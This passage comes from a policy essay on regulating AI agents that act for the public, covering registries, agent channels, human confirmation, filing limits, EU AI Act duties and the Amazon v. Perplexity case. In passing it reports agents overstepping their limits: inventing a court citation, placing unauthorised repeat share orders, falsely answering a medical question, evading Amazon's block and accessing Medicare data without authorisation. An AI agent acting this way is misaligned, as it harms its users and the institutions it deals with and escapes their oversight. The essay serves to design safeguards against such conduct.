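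The scheme could also make governments dependent on its inventors. Most of the authors work for Nooriam, an Australian company that has applied for patents on the architecture and maintains the protocols the architecture would use. The protocols are open, and the authors suggest that an independent standards body could take over maintaining them. A government could also choose another supplier for the registry. Even so, it should settle the patent terms before making registration compulsory. It should also wait for a trial, since the authors have so far only planned a simulation to compare some of the safeguards.

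Other proposals require less of users. Blycha and colleagues describe one by Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar, with three tiers. The first gives an agent an identifier. The second records its function, its permissions and who is responsible for it, and offers legal protections to encourage sign-ups. The third adds a surety bond, which could pay people the agent harms. A bond might compensate the landlord for his wasted evening, but the people with the least money would find it hardest to post one.

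No government appears to require registration of AI agents that act for members of the public. The closest legal equivalent is the European Union's planned database, which will list high-risk AI systems and their providers, but not whom a particular agent acts for or what that person has authorised.

A full registry seems excessive for the woman's $1,800 claim. It is easier to justify when a company uses agents to file thousands of claims, because the company has the resources for the paperwork and its mistakes affect many more people.

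### A separate entrance for agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* also proposes "agent channels", which separate agents' traffic from other traffic. A court could offer an interface for agents alongside its website for people. The interface would record each request and run checks that don't need a judge. For example, it could look up every citation and return any filing with an invented citation before the landlord saw it. A broker's channel could reject the repeated share orders, and a renewal service's channel could require the laboratory report instead of accepting an agent's "yes".

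The channel would close the gap left when no one reads a filing before it goes out, and it would cost users little if the court provided it free. The court would have to pay for and maintain it, and the institution would have to protect the details of people's disputes or illnesses held in the log. Several brokers already run channels of this kind.

Even if an institution provides a separate channel for agents, they may still use the ordinary website, especially if the channel is slower or stricter. The institution could make the channel attractive by catching mistakes there without penalizing them. Or it could try to ban agents from everywhere else, as Amazon did.

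#### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay out of customers' accounts, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that Comet did neither, and that Amazon couldn't tell the assistant from a human shopper. According to the complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity evaded a technical barrier within 24 hours by updating its software.

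Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its AI assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found that a customer's permission was not enough if Amazon had refused access.

The Ninth Circuit paused that order within days and threw it out on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The federal law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the court read "access" as entering the computer system. Comet runs on the customer's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions, and the customer's browser then communicates with Amazon.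 The customer was therefore the one accessing Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool.

The judges also thought Amazon had shown little harm. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

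The ruling concerned only a temporary order, so Amazon could still win at trial on fuller evidence. The court left open claims under contract and tort law. It also said that the answer could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose provider's servers contact the website directly. Many agents run on their provider's computers rather than the user's, so the ruling may not protect them.

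Amazon has since changed its approach. In September it began to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a pop-up telling customers that access by an unauthorised agent broke the terms they had agreed to. Amazon also complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details, though Meta had said at launch that Muse couldn't see passwords. In an amended complaint against Perplexity, filed on 21 September, Amazon relies more on contract law and accuses the company of misleading the appeals court. That claim was unresolved when Constantin wrote.

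So far, Amazon can refuse a customer's agent if it can recognise one, but it has failed to get a court to bar such agents under hacking law. It could also act against customers. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon apparently suspended some customers' accounts, then reversed course. The article argues that pursuing users may be the more appropriate legal remedy, because principals answer for their agents. Punishing its own customers is awkward for a shop, but courts already sanction the people who file papers.

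A shop such as Amazon can usually refuse to deal with someone, but a public institution such as a court has to give people a way to be heard. A court could return a paper that came from an unidentified agent, much as federal courts can strike an unsigned one. Refusing the person as well would be much harder to justify. The court would have to keep paper forms and a clerk's counter, and its staff would need to let relatives and carers help people.

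A total ban would also meet resistance. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute supported Perplexity in the appeal (*Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026), as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla. People with disabilities might object that they can't use the website without an agent. They may not succeed under existing law, since a Florida appeals court has held that the Americans with Disabilities Act didn't entitle a self-represented litigant to use AI. But a court could still choose to accommodate them.

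### Asking the person first

An institution could accept an agent's work but hold the final step until the user approves it. For example, if a woman's agent prepared a small claim against her landlord, the court would send her a copy of the filing and send nothing to the landlord until she confirmed it.

This works only if the agent can't give the approval itself, as it can with tastytrade's 60-second codes. The institution could send the request to a phone or security key that the agent doesn't control. In the design by Blycha and colleagues, the person sees an exact description of the act and the approval permits only that act, so an agent couldn't get consent for 20 shares and then buy 200.

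Confirmation would have helped with two of the woman's three mistakes. Of these measures, only confirmation could correct a false answer when the institution has no record to check the answer against.

| Measure | Invented decision in the small claim | 200 shares instead of 20 | False answer about the blood test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Shows the court whose claim it is | Stops the repeats if it caps the day's total | Shows that an agent gave the answer |
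| Registry | Also lets the court refuse unregistered agents | Same as a credential, if the broker checks it | Same as a credential |
| Separate channel | Can look up the citation and return the paper | Can reject duplicate orders | Can ask for the laboratory report |
| Human confirmation | She could check the citation but probably wouldn't | She would see ten requests and could refuse nine | She would probably remember missing the test |

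Institutions should ask people to confirm an agent's act only when it is hard to undo, so that people keep reading the requests. Dropping a lawsuit, accepting a settlement or answering a medical question would need confirmation, but looking up a hearing date would not. Some people use an agent because they can't easily read a screen or deal with forms, so they would need to be able to confirm by telephone or through a helper they had named.

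A court could adopt a confirmation step for self-represented litigants with little new law, because Rule 11 already requires them to sign their papers personally. The rule doesn't address signatures typed by software, and the step would settle that question in practice. Some brokers already use a similar step voluntarily.

#### Limits and fees

Requiring a person to confirm each motion an agent drafts does little to limit the number filed, because a determined person can approve a hundred of them. Graciela Dela Torre allegedly filed 21 motions with ChatGPT's help, and an agent could draft that many in an afternoon.

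Suppose a court accepted five agent-drafted papers a month in each case and held any others until a clerk released them. Most litigants would never notice the limit. The court would have to count papers by person or by case rather than by agent, since anyone who reached the limit with one agent could start another. It would also need an exception for emergencies, such as a request to stop an eviction the next morning.

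A limit for each case would miss bulk filers. A debt collector that sues 4,000 people once each would stay well within it, even if its agent repeated the same error in every claim. The court would need a second limit on how many new cases a company's agent could open in a day before a person at the company had reviewed a sample.

Fees are a cruder tool. If a court gave each litigant three free agent-filed papers a month and charged $5 for each one after that, someone who filed 30 would pay $135, which might be a burden for a tenant but hardly for a company. Waiving the fee for poor litigants would protect the tenant, but it would also remove the restraint on any serial filer who qualified. Charging extra for agent-filed papers would also give people a reason to hide their agents. Courts already charge filing fees regardless of who drafted the papers, but none seems to charge extra for an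 agent's papers.

### Duties on the companies that supply agents

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious law on AI providers. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A general assistant that both files claims and buys shares has no single intended use to classify.

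The companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks. Providers of high-risk systems will have to register them and report serious incidents once the Act's delayed high-risk rules take effect, which for some systems won't be until August 2028. The duty to report requires a causal link between the AI system and the incident, which may be hard to establish when one company supplies the model, another the agent and a third the website where the incident happened.

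Regulators will be able to demand documents, enter premises and order a provider to withdraw a system. In some circumstances they will also be able to ask other companies to cut off the interface through which people reach it. But Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that regulators have the staff to use these powers well. The EU's AI Office reportedly employed 125 people across all its work in late 2025, while METR, a nonprofit that tests mainly for the dangers of autonomous AI, employed 30 for that task alone. A person harmed by an agent can't sue under the AI Act and would have to rely on other laws.

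#### Governing the setting

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU Act mostly regulates models and systems as if their risks were settled when they went on sale, but an agent's risks depend on the tools, permissions and interfaces it has. They cite Anthropic's experiment with an AI agent that ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation at *The Wall Street Journal*. They conclude that governance should turn to the settings where agents operate and to the laws that already shape those settings, such as contract, tort and financial regulation.

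This is persuasive, and the woman's week supports it. Even if its developer had designed it badly, her agent could do no damage at a broker that gave it read-only access, and little at one that rejected duplicate orders. The approach also avoids a weakness of the frontier AI laws in California and New York, which cover only large developers and so may miss a small company that sells a filing agent.

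This approach leaves much of the work to the institutions. Stockbrokers can afford to build controls, but a town court with two clerks probably can't, and many small, separate systems could be harder to use than a single rule for providers. Gardhouse and colleagues leave the details to future research. A state could reduce the cost by building one channel for all of its courts.

Singapore has partly done this with its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and access before deploying it, give it a traceable identity and require human approval at important points. It also advises them to divide responsibility clearly among their managers, technical teams and the staff who use the agent, to use contracts to settle what model developers and other suppliers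 are responsible for, and to tell outside users what the agent can do.

The framework is voluntary and written for the organisation that deploys the agent. It would help a Singaporean company that offered a filing agent to the public. It gives much less guidance to a court that receives the agent's filings, has no contract with the company and may not know the company exists.

#### Keeping records and blocking acts

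Two duties on providers would help institutions wherever the agent ran. The first is to keep a reliable record of what each agent did and who instructed it. Without that record, neither the woman nor the broker can show whether the software ignored her order for 20 shares or she typed the wrong number.

Blycha and colleagues explain that chaining each log entry to the one before lets an auditor detect any later change, but doesn't reveal an act that the software never logged. Every outgoing action therefore has to pass through a control point that records it before letting it proceed. A rule that only required providers to keep logs would not guarantee such a control point.

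The record would also hold the woman's questions about her landlord and her health. A sensible rule would require the provider to delete the record after a set period, and an opponent to get a court order before reading it.

An Australian parliamentary committee proposed in October 2026 that a standing committee publish details of AI agents' unauthorised actions. The proposal followed an agent's unauthorised access to data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Publishing these details would help other institutions learn which products to watch, but it wouldn't by itself require private providers to keep the underlying records.

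The provider's second duty is to block certain acts unless the user confirms them. A provider could stop its agent from signing a court paper or answering a question about medical tests without the user's confirmation. This would protect users even when they deal with institutions that have no controls. But as with liability for legal advice, heavy penalties could lead providers to block such tasks altogether.

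No general duty of either kind seems to apply yet to the sort of assistant the woman rents. Governments can also sue after something goes wrong. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, claiming that the company had developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. The case may clarify what precautions the law requires of a large developer. It won't help with an agent that someone builds from an open model and runs on a home computer. That agent has no provider to keep its log or block its worst mistakes, so the only checks on it are those at the institution it contacts.
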